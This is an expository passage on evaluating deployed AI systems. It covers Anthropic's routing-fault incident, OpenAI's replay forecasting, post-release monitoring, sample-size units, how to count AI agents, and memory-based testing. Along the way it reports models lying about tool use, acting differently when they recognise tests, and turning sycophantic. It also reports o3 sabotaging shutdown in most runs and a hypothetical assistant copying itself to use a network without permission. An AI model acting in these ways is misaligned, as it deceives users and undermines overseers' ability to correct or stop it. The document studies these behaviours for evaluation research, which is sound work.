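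An average over requests would barely have changed. Suppose misrouted requests failed 20 percentage points more often than the rest. If they made up 0.8% of traffic, they would lower the overall success rate by 0.16 points, and even in the worst hour by only 3.2 points. A tester who sent 500 separate requests in mid-August would have expected about four to reach the wrong servers.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the faults. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so a task could still end in a pass. The evaluations were noisy, and the company had not been running them continuously on the systems that served users. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.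 The company has since built evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on live systems. It also asked users to keep reporting problems.

### Replaying recorded conversations

Those checks take place after users have the system. OpenAI has tried to predict how a new model will behave in use by testing it on conversations people had with the previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

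1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of bad behaviour, then use a language model to grade every reply for each known kind.
4. Use the share of bad replies as the forecast, and compare it with the rate in real conversations after release.

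OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises a study that used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The study expresses forecast errors as ratios, so if the real rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of two. The summary gives a median error of a factor of 1.5.

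Replay correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 comparisons (92%) where the behaviour's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right (54%).

Replay was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared replay's forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. The researchers point out that it was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is weaker support than it sounds, because nobody can identify those behaviours before release, and the assumption of no change is certain to be wrong about them.

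Replay estimated the rate better than the existing tests did for 6 of 9 kinds of forbidden content (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected an error in the existing tests' estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result should not count as confirmatory. They had also revised the replay forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the data used to check them.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated setting. That setting caused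 most of the large errors, and with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's and say they have since fixed this. For these behaviours, small differences in serving and tools caused larger errors than the change in users' conversations did.

Tools are hard to reproduce because their results depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools. At first, a model shown a real and a simulated record and asked which was real chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the imitator received the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, past tool results and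 read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Replayed conversations have a clear advantage over ordinary tests because they are harder to recognise as tests, and models may behave differently when they recognise one. When asked whether a record came from a test, GPT-5.2 answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones, but for about 99% or more of the records from standard evaluations.

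### What replay cannot show

Replay covers only one reply. If the new model's answer would have led the user to ask something different, the record doesn't contain that question. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments, but the longer a task runs, the more the conversation could diverge from the recorded one. People may also bring new kinds of work to a more capable model, and old conversations won't include work that nobody had yet tried.

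Replays can also miss rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at failures that occur about once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. OpenAI therefore still uses tests designed to provoke serious failures.

The sample also left out business accounts, the API, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses. The grading is limited too, because some kinds of deception are visible only in the model's written reasoning, and future models may reason less openly.

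Outsiders rarely have such records, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. AI Evaluation Digest rates WildChat highly as a cheap complement to full simulations, but predictions based on it picked the better-behaved of two models only 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that 95% of WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outside auditor could use such forecasts to tell common problems from very rare ones, but not to choose between two similar models.

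### Monitoring after release

Once a system is in use, its operator can measure results directly, but there is little agreement on how. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. It sorts monitoring by what is being checked: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is consistent, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on society. The report collects the views of people in the field, who repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, but it does not measure how common each problem is.

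Several of the difficulties they raised affect the shop. Nobody grades live requests automatically, so correct answers may be late, expensive or unavailable. When a model, its host and the shop's own software belong to different companies, each company holds only some of the records. Pop-up surveys are a poor substitute for grading, because most customers ignore them and unhappy ones are more likely to reply. Detailed records make faults easier to trace but put customers' privacy at risk.

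Even with reliable grades, small changes take time to detect. Suppose staff grade a random sample of 200 requests each week, and the assistant normally succeeds on 92% of them. The shop investigates whenever the weekly figure falls more than three standard errors below that, or below about 86%. False alarms would be rare, but if the true rate fell to 88%, the chance of an alarm in any one week would be about 22%, so the shop would wait four or five weeks on average. Setting the threshold closer to 92% would shorten the wait but produce more false alarms.

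The shop could learn more by also running a fixed set of old requests every week through the same service its customers use. If the score on the fixed set falls, the configuration or the way it is served has probably changed. If that score holds steady while the live sample gets worse, a change in the customers or their requests is the more likely cause. The two checks could still miss a fault that affects a small share of users, like the one at Anthropic in August 2025, unless the shop also records which server handled each request and compares results across servers.

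## What counts as one system when software can be copied?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether language models would break a promise to a friend to save a stranger's money. She asks one model 1,000 times, each time in a new conversation, and it answers "yes" 700 times. Her paper reports a rate of 70% with "n = 1,000".

The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% interval from about 67% to 73%. That is a sound estimate of how often this configuration answers "yes" to this wording. It provides little evidence about other dilemmas, because she tried only one, and even small changes to that one might alter the result. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes research in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences.

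For a claim about language models in general, 1,000 runs of one model are a sample of one (n = 1). The runs contain no information about how much models differ from one another, so the researcher can't calculate a standard error for that claim.

Studying one model can still support some conclusions. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that most current studies test claims of the form "there is a model that can do this", which a single example can prove. It also says that results can safely be generalised to the same model with the same settings and similar prompts. But asking one model to play 1,000 people doesn't produce 1,000 independent participants, because they all come from the same model.

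### What "n" can refer to

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, separates three units that researchers often confuse. The unit of observation is one response to one item in one session. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion.

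The experimental unit depends on the study:

| Study | Experimental unit |
| --- | --- |
| Comparing several models | The model |
| Varying the prompt given to one model | The prompt condition |
| Rerunning one model to test its reliability | The session or run |

If a researcher runs each model 20 times and averages the results before comparing models, her unit of analysis is the model, even though she has 20 observations of each.

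Pseudoreplication is the mistake, described earlier, of counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from independent units. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, gives the example of a simulated network. A million data packets from one run, with one network layout and one random seed, are "one experimental unit, observed a million times". The guide advises researchers to find the level at which the conditions vary independently and to summarise each unit at that level with one number.

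It is easy to overstate the sample size when testing language models because extra responses are so easy to generate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a test prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them as one unit. For one measurement, counting the responses separately would have made the effective sample size more than 100 times too large. The researchers disclose that, despite this rule, they counted individual rows when they reused one of their statistics.

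Psychology researchers also run into problems when they treat runs of one model as separate people. When many people guess a quantity, their errors partly cancel, so the average guess is often accurate. According to Lin, language models have failed to reproduce this "wisdom of crowds" because their errors are not independent enough.

### The design effect

With several models, a researcher can calculate how much the repeated runs are worth. The survey statistician Leslie Kish defined the design effect as

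design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of runs per model and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same model. ρ is also the share of the total variance that lies between models. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0, every run counts in full. If ρ is 1, a model gives the same result every time and extra runs of it add nothing.

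Suppose the researcher runs 20 models 50 times each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 49 = 25.5, so the 1,000 runs have an effective sample size of about 39. If about half of the answers are "yes", the standard error is 8 points instead of the 1.6 points she would get from n = 1,000. A rate of 56% would then be less than one standard error above 50%, but wrongly using n = 1,000 would put it almost four standard errors above.

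It may seem odd that 20 models can give an effective sample of 39. The figure counts single runs that each come from a different model, and an average over 50 runs tells the researcher more about a model than one run does. The limit with 20 models is 20/0.5 = 40, however many times she runs them. With the same 1,000 runs, she would learn much more by testing more models:

| Models | Runs of each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
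| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 500.5 | 2 |
| 20 | 50 | 25.5 | 39 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 182 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

The first row assumes that she already knows ρ, which she could not estimate from one model. The formula is the earlier split between V_between and V_within in another form, with models in place of items.

As with repeated runs of an item, the simplest remedy is to average each language model's runs and analyse the 20 averages. Lin notes that when every language model has the same number of runs, averaging gives the same answer as a multilevel model, which estimates the variation at every level at once. Multilevel models need perhaps 20 or more language models to give stable estimates. Lin advises researchers who have fewer than five to describe the ones they tested and not generalise to others.

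Even 20 models may be too few for ordinary significance tests. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters, and warns that with 11 to 20 models, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. To compare the cultural values in 20 models' answers, the study used the written scenario as the unit of analysis. It found that the models stayed in much the same order when the role, topic, language or temperature changed, although some scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Treating scenarios as the unit supports a conclusion about these 20 models on similar scenarios, but not about other models.

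### Why 20 models may count as fewer

The calculation above assumes that the models are independent, but *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* argues that they are not. Developers train their models on much of the same text, build new versions from old ones, and sometimes train a model on another model's answers.

Suppose the 20 models belong to four families of five, and the correlation between the averages of two models in the same family is 0.6. The design effect is then 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4, so the 20 models provide about as much information as six independent ones. If the families also resemble each other, the equivalent number is lower.

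Researchers test models that are popular, cheap or easy to run, rather than drawing them at random from a complete list, and companies keep releasing new ones. A margin of error for "language models in general" is therefore reliable only to the extent that other models resemble the ones in the study.

### How much models differ

If all models behaved alike, ρ would be zero and 1,000 runs of one model would be as good as one run of each of 1,000 models. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) measured how much models differ by having ten open-weight language models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including how concrete or exciting a word is and whether it seems masculine or feminine. Each model rated each word five times per scale at a temperature of 1, which produced about 74.9 million usable ratings.

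They divided each rating into parts:

rating = overall mean + word + model + model-and-word combination + residual

The word term is the part of the rating that the models share. The model term is one model's general tendency, such as giving every word a high rating. The combination term covers consistent differences that these two don't explain, such as one model repeatedly rating "thunder" as more exciting than its general tendency and the other models' ratings would suggest. Random variation between repeated ratings goes into the residual.

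On average, agreement about words accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the combination term for 16.9%. The combination term ranged from 4.8% for how positive or negative a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. Response habits and the residual made up the other 51%, and response habits were substantial in the ratings of morality. Kriegmair and Wulff also simulated data in which no model had word-specific differences. The analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to such differences, so the 16.9% is not a product of the method.

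The differences also formed a pattern across scales. A model's departures on 13 scales explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variance in its departures on the remaining scale as other models' departures did.

These figures give a rough lower limit for ρ. When models rate one word repeatedly, the word term is the same for every rating, which leaves 67.9% of the variance. The combination term alone makes up a quarter of this remainder, and response habits would increase the share. With ρ at 0.25, the 50 ratings of a word (five from each of ten models) would have an effective sample size of 25, so the true effective sample size is probably no higher than that.

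The evidence is stronger for these ten models than for models in general. Two came from Alibaba and two from OpenAI, so there may be fewer than ten independent models, and collecting more ratings would not add any. Each model also received the same fixed instructions for a scale, so some of the 16.9% could reflect how it responds to that wording. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist in richer contexts or affect what models do in practice.

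### Five candidates for one system

These calculations treat a model as one unit, but the unit could instead be the weights, a configuration, a running copy or a group of copies that work together. It could also be a persona, meaning the character a model adopts, such as a helpful assistant.

Three cases at the online shop show how the definition of one system changes the count. In the first, the owner copies the shop's assistant, along with its six months of notes, to the furniture site, where the copy starts adding its own notes. In the second, the vendor retires the model, and the owner gives the same notes and instructions to the model that replaces it. In the third, a controller gives parts of each request to five subagents, which run the same model with different instructions.

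| Unit | Assistant and its copy | Before and after the update | Controller and five subagents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Configuration | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Persona | 1, unless their notes change how they behave | 1 if the new model behaves alike, otherwise 2 | 1 or more |
| Running copy | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Cooperating group | 2 if they work separately | 1 if the work carries on | 1 |

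In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of several similar candidates, if any, could be a mind. Many of the objections they review also matter for testing. For example, the same weights can produce very different behaviour in different contexts, so a test score only describes how the weights behave in the context tested.

Hardware would be a poor unit because successive parts of one conversation can run in different data centres, and a single processor can handle several conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin instead favour counting the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computation happens. This is close to the "running copy" described in the first section.

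That view runs into difficulty when a product switches models in the middle of a conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers would count the whole conversation as one "thread", but Beckmann and Butlin would count a new individual after the switch. They argue that a model's later steps depend on stored internal results from earlier steps as well as the words in the transcript. After processing 100 tokens, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to results stored at earlier positions when it predicts what follows the next token. A different model can't use those results and has to process the text again. It may still be natural for a customer to judge the whole conversation, but an engineer looking for a fault needs to know which model wrote each reply.

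The case for counting personas as separate systems rests partly on experiments in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gave it a malicious character even on unrelated subjects. Research on models' internal representations suggests that such characters have a stable basis inside the model. If so, testing one persona could help predict its behaviour on subjects the test didn't cover, and two products with the same weights but different personas would need separate tests. But testers have no agreed rule for telling a change of tone from a change of persona. Beckmann and Butlin prefer a different view, though they regard two persona-based views as serious alternatives.

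### Counting agents by their goals

Legal responsibility raises the same problem. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine that in 2030 someone lets an AI assistant improve their home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open models to test nearby networks. Months later, the FBI finds that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. A version of the assistant that nobody claims appears in the logs, and the small models no longer exist. The original assistant and its copies could count as one agent or as 18.

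Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to the people responsible for it. "Thick" identification picks out AI agents with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty can influence the agent that caused the harm.

They illustrate the second task with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants, they act as one agent, and punishing only one would not stop the other from carrying on. The number of agents therefore depends on how the twins' goals are related, even though there are two bodies in both cases.

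By this standard, the shop's controller and subagents could be one agent, and the assistant and its copy could be two if they came to pursue different goals. But goals are hard to observe. Arbel and colleagues accept that two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. It is also unclear how much of an agent an operator can replace before it becomes a different agent.

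The proposed solution is a legal entity called an A-corp, which people own and AIs run. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its official acts would carry a digital certificate. The certificate would largely achieve thin identification by linking each act to a registered owner. Thick identification relies on a prediction that AIs in charge of an A-corp's money and computing power would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, so that over time the legal entity would match a real group with common goals. This prediction is unconfirmed, though plausible for agents that protect their resources well.

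Arbel and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt added that the computer held the model's only copy and that the model would never run again, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues suggest that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The added wording may instead have made resistance a more likely continuation of the story. Asking the model what it is would not settle the question, because models often adopt whatever identity the conversation suggests.

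### Testing whether an agent stays the same

Another approach is to measure how similar an agent remains over time without first deciding how many agents there are. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) proposes five such measures.

| Measure | What the tester does |
| --- | --- |
| Identifiability | Starts many copies from one prompt and finds how many describe themselves in the expected way |
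| Continuity | Gives the agent a fact, such as an ID number, and asks for it later |
| Consistency | Asks the same question in different words and compares the answers |
| Persistence | Compares the agent's accounts of itself and its goals from one session to the next |
| Recovery | Misleads the agent, corrects it and measures how far it returns to its earlier answers |

In the first experiments, the agents' descriptions of themselves moved further from the starting prompt as the interactions went on. The shop could use such measures to see whether the assistant and its copy were becoming less alike, but it would still have to decide how large a difference makes them two systems.

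The persistence score is hard to use for that decision because it divides each change between sessions by the largest difference between any two sessions. With only two sessions, these are the same number, so the score is close to zero even if the change was tiny. With more sessions, one agent can change 50 times as much as another and get almost the same score if its changes follow the same pattern. A tester would do better to report the differences themselves.

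Self-descriptions may also miss changes that matter to the shop. An assistant could describe itself in the same words every week while its refund decisions changed. Repeating the same requests many times before and after an update, as Xu and Wu did with three GPT versions, gives more direct evidence of such changes.

### Matching the unit to the question

The best unit depends on what the tester wants to know. That choice also determines what has to vary independently in the test.

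| Question | Unit to evaluate | What the test should vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could anyone get this model to do something dangerous? | Weights | Instructions, tools and settings |
| How often will a fresh copy of the shop's assistant succeed? | Configuration | Customer requests |
| Does a model keep the same character on new subjects? | Persona | Subjects and conversations |
| How do months of notes affect the assistant? | Running copy | Copies with separately collected notes |
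| Can the controller and subagents complete a refund? | Cooperating group | Requests, with a complete attempt by the whole group at each |
| Do language models in general keep promises? | Model, grouped by family | Families and the models in them |

Weights are the right unit for the first question, whether a model can do a task, because anyone who has them can change everything else. One success shows that the model can do the task, but even after a thousand failures with one set of instructions, different instructions might work.

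For the second question, the number of running copies the shop uses doesn't matter. If 200 copies start from the same state and share nothing, sending each one request is the same experiment as resetting one copy before each of 200 requests, because both test a single configuration 200 times.

Copies that keep their own notes can diverge, so the requests that one copy handles form a cluster. Suppose ten copies with separate notes handle 100 requests each, and the correlation between results from the same copy is 0.1. Because each copy handles many requests, even this weak correlation produces a design effect of 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.9. The 1,000 requests therefore give about as much information as 92 independent requests would about how such copies perform on average.

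When a controller runs five subagents, 30 complete attempts give 30 results rather than 180, because the six copies in each attempt share a plan and depend on each other's work. The tester might still examine each copy's steps to find where an attempt went wrong.

Requiring everyone to use one unit would make results easier to compare and would stop researchers from choosing, after seeing their data, the count that gave the smallest margin of error. Lin recommends defining the unit of analysis before the experiment, which also prevents that abuse but lets different studies use different units. A law might need one registered entity to hold responsible, but if a controller and its subagents were registered as one company, a tester would still have to work out how many independent results they had produced.

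The philosophers and computer scientists who have studied the problem also doubt that one answer will serve every purpose. Perrier and Bennett say that no single definition of agency suits all contexts, and Beckmann and Butlin cite Jones and colleagues, who argue that people can count language models at different levels in different contexts. Suppose the copy at the furniture site writes an incorrect note about a refund rule and then refuses 40 valid refunds. The owner has to repay 40 customers, and an engineer has to correct one note. A tester studying how assistants with memory go wrong has one case, and would need to look at other copies to learn whether it was unusual.

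## What does resetting a system before each test leave out?

Resetting lets the owner of the furniture site test whether the incorrect note caused the 40 refusals. She can restore the assistant to its state just after it wrote the note, start two copies, delete the note from one, and give both the same 40 requests. But a stateless test, which wipes the copy before every item, removes the notes and files that the assistant would have in real use.

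### Experiments from a saved state

An evaluator can save everything a running copy has accumulated and start any number of new copies from that point. If two groups of copies differ in only one way, any difference in their results that is too large to be chance must be due to it.

Suppose the shop saves its assistant after 100 sessions and gives 40 copies the same difficult refund request. Twenty copies keep the notes from those sessions, and 18 of them handle the request correctly. The other 20 start without notes, and 10 of them succeed. The success rates differ by 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 14 to 66 points. The notes help with this request, but 20 runs per group are too few to estimate precisely how much.

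The notes also make the model's input longer, and extra text alone can change its answers. A third group of 20 copies could be given unrelated notes of the same length. If 18 of those copies also succeeded, what the assistant had learned in its 100 sessions would not explain the improvement.

All the copies with real notes share one history, so the shop has a sample of one for judging whether such notes help assistants in general. It could save ten assistants that had served different customers, compare each with copies of itself without notes, and analyse the ten differences. The same method works for testing a change of persona, model or instructions.

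### What a reset cannot restore

Resetting an assistant does not reset the people and systems around it, so a second test starts under different conditions from the first. Suppose a shop's assistant offers a customer £20 to settle a complaint, and the shop then restores an earlier copy of the assistant to see what happens without the offer. The customer still knows about the £20. Rival shops may also have changed their prices, and a supplier's software may have stored the first round of a negotiation.

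A simulation can restore everything at once, but simulated customers may behave differently from real ones, and replayed conversations cover only the next reply.

The shop could instead assign new customers at random to copies with and without notes. This would need many more runs, because customers differ in ways that copies don't. The comparison would also be less reliable if customers influenced each other, for example by telling friends that the assistant hands out £20.

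### The same questions from 800 accounts

Benchmarks usually reset a model before each question, but many people use assistants that remember them. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, such as films, restaurants or companies. Two were MMLU questions, and two came from ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API, without memory.

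On all nine recommendation prompts, answers varied more between users than between stateless runs. Tesla appeared in 93% of the stateless lists of companies but only 35% of the users' lists, and Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%, respectively. On one MMLU question, the users' answers included all four options.

The study also tried three kinds of simulated user, which are much cheaper than recruiting people.

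| Simulated user | What the model received before the prompt |
| --- | --- |
| History | A randomly chosen conversation from WildChat |
| Retrieval | A WildChat conversation closely related to the prompt |
| Profile | A short description of an invented person |

Profiles tended to produce the most varied recommendations, even more varied than those of real users, so they may overstate how much answers differ between people.

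To see the effect on a whole benchmark, the researchers tested each model on 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users of the history type and ten of the profile type. The scores varied more than in stateless runs, and some of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores fell below its entire stateless range. The spread was comparable to the 3.7 points between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard that uses these questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that personalisation could completely reorder such a ranking. That could happen only if memory affected the models unequally or the tester gave them different users, since an equal change to every score would leave the order the same.

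On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one simulated user with a history an answer that was missing from ten stateless runs. Some of these answers would have appeared without any history. If a stateless model gives a certain answer 10% of the time, there is a 23% chance it is missing from one set of ten runs and present in the next ten. The study doesn't report how often a second set of stateless runs gave answers that were missing from the first.

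The results for real users have other limits. The researchers deliberately chose four benchmark questions on which even stateless answers varied, so those results don't show how often memory changes answers on a typical benchmark. Both models were small, and newer ones have since replaced them. According to the preprint by Wang and colleagues, 1,606 people began the survey and 800 finished it. Some who left didn't want to log in or create an account.

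Memory may explain only part of the difference between users' results and those from stateless runs. Chat products can give a model instructions, tools and information that it doesn't receive through the API. Comparing each account with its memory switched on and off would have separated the effect of memory from these other effects.

### One user's answers and everyone's answers

In a later study, *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 histories from real conversations, each including a preference that a user had expressed. They paired each history with an open question on a related subject and asked each of six newer models the question ten times. They gave the models no history, the full history, or what one of five memory systems had retrieved from it.

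With no history, GPT-6 Sol gave an average of 3.7 meaningfully different answers in ten runs of each question. With the full history it gave 3.5, and with the memory systems between 2.2 and 2.8. Averaged over the memory systems, all ten answers were equivalent for about 34% of the questions, compared with 6% with no history. Since the full history contained everything the memory systems had, most of the narrowing probably came from how those systems selected and summarised it. The effect would be smaller on most factual questions, because Tan and colleagues kept only questions that had received varied answers in a trial without history.

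Memory made answers more alike in this study, while in the study of 800 accounts users' answers were more varied than stateless ones. These findings can both be true if memory narrows the range of answers each user gets, but in a different way for each user. Suppose a model without memory recommends a thriller, a comedy or a documentary with equal probability. With memory, it always recommends thrillers to one user, comedies to another and documentaries to a third. Here, rerunning a stateless copy exaggerates how much one user's answers vary and hides the differences between users. To measure both, a tester needs several saved user histories and several runs from each.

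Memory can also make advice worse. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations between 38 US students and GPT 4.1 Mini, averaging 90 queries per student. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without this material, and used a language model to judge whether the advice was too agreeable. Adding a memory profile of the student increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It had no significant effect on GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

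The researchers also tried artificial conversations that did not come from the students. These increased excessive agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so for some models any earlier conversation has an effect. The third group in the shop's experiment is meant to detect such effects.

### Separating memory, persona and model

Copies that start out identical may behave differently once they have collected different notes. Watching agents in use makes it hard to show that the notes are responsible, because other things usually differ as well. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. In early April, the agents' self-directed writing was hard to tell apart by content. By mid-May it was much more distinct, although their conversations with one another remained similar.

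The study doesn't show that memory caused the agents to diverge. The agents ran on four different models, and the researchers changed the agents' instructions and software during the study. If the choice of model had been the only cause, the agents should have differed from the start, but the new instructions could have brought out differences between the models later.

Evidence from other groups of agents is mixed. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) describes work by Takata, Masumori and Ikegami in which initially identical agents developed different behaviour and personalities by talking in groups. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that interacting models instead tended to converge in what they said. Removing their memory made the wording more varied but not the meaning.

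Saving an agent's state allows a more direct test. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) built a simulated world in which 50 agents with different personas could write to each other and keep notes. At set times, the researchers saved every agent and tested a copy of each outside the world, so the test did not affect what happened next.

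They also added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and paired it with each of 20 ordinary agents. For each pair, they swapped personas or memories between saved copies of the two agents, then gave every copy a set of personality tests. The table shows how far the results were from those of a typical ordinary agent, on a scale where 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian agent's memory |
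| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary persona | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.57 | 0.90 |

Giving an ordinary agent the authoritarian agent's memory moved its score from 0.19 to 0.60, or 58% of the way to the authoritarian agent's 0.90. Giving it the authoritarian persona instead moved it 54% of the way. A test of the persona with an empty memory would therefore miss an influence about as strong as the persona itself. Memory's slightly larger effect was statistically significant, but all 20 pairs included the same authoritarian agent, and another agent's memory might matter more or less.

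The researchers then restarted the world after one exchange. By that time, the authoritarian agent had stopped acting. An ordinary agent that kept its own persona but received the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation history took no actions in 24 hours, while an unaltered copy took 49. This result comes from a single pair, and it doesn't separate the effect of the memory from that of the conversation history.

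Changing the underlying model also had a large effect. With the same personas, agents running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B stayed in regular contact with an average of 3.2 others. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed in regular contact with 39 of the 49 available, though the researchers ran that version of the world only once.

Ten runs of the Qwen version from identical starting conditions showed which events were likely to recur. Twenty-three pairs of agents formed a lasting connection in at least four of the ten runs, compared with about 12 expected if each agent kept its usual number of partners but chose them at random. A single run could not have shown which connections were due to chance. Ten runs with another model, Llama 4 Scout, showed no such excess, so the finding may not extend beyond the original configuration.

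### Tests that let experience build up

A stateful test lets a copy of a system keep what it learns from one item to the next. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models through 352 tasks in 18 simulated workplaces. Each model did every series of tasks twice from the same starting point, once keeping its notes and once losing them after each task. At 26 points, something in a workplace changed without notice. For example, a delivery folder might move while the delivery rules stayed the same.

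| Model | Notes cleared | Notes kept | Notes kept, first task after a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | 66.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.8 | 54.7 | 30.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8 | 74.0 | 39.1 |

The scores are out of 100. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Luna look equally good in the stateless version, but GPT-5.5 is more than 11 points ahead when both keep their notes. GPT-5.4 scores below Qwen3.5-35B-A3B without notes but well above it with notes. Someone choosing a long-term assistant from the stateless scores could easily pick the wrong one.

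The size of the gap between the first two columns depends on the test's design. Huang and colleagues limited each agent's resources so that it could not rediscover everything for every task. With looser limits, clearing the notes would probably do less harm. Each model completed only one series per workplace in each condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

Old notes can mislead an agent when its surroundings change. After the first task affected by a change, no model had correctly recorded more than 38% of the new information. The low scores in the last column suggest that changes also hurt performance, but the tasks in that column may have been harder than the rest. A tester could check by saving the agent just before a change, then giving the same task to one copy in the changed surroundings and another in the original ones.

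*AMemGym* (2026) measures memory over time by asking the same set of questions after each period of conversation. It also estimates how much of the result is due to memory:

memory score = (score − guessing score)/(score with the true facts supplied − guessing score)

Suppose an assistant scores 61% on a test where guessing would score 25%, and it scores 85% when the tester supplies the facts it should have remembered. Its memory score is (61 − 25)/(85 − 25), or 0.6. If its test score later fell to 49% while the other two figures stayed the same, its memory score would fall to 0.4, which would point to a memory problem rather than poorer reasoning.

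In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), an assistant's early mistakes carry over into later sessions, so if it deletes something it needs for a later task, that task fails too. This is realistic, but it makes it hard to tell whether several failures come from one mistake or several. A tester could restart copies from a corrected state before each failed task and see which failures disappear.

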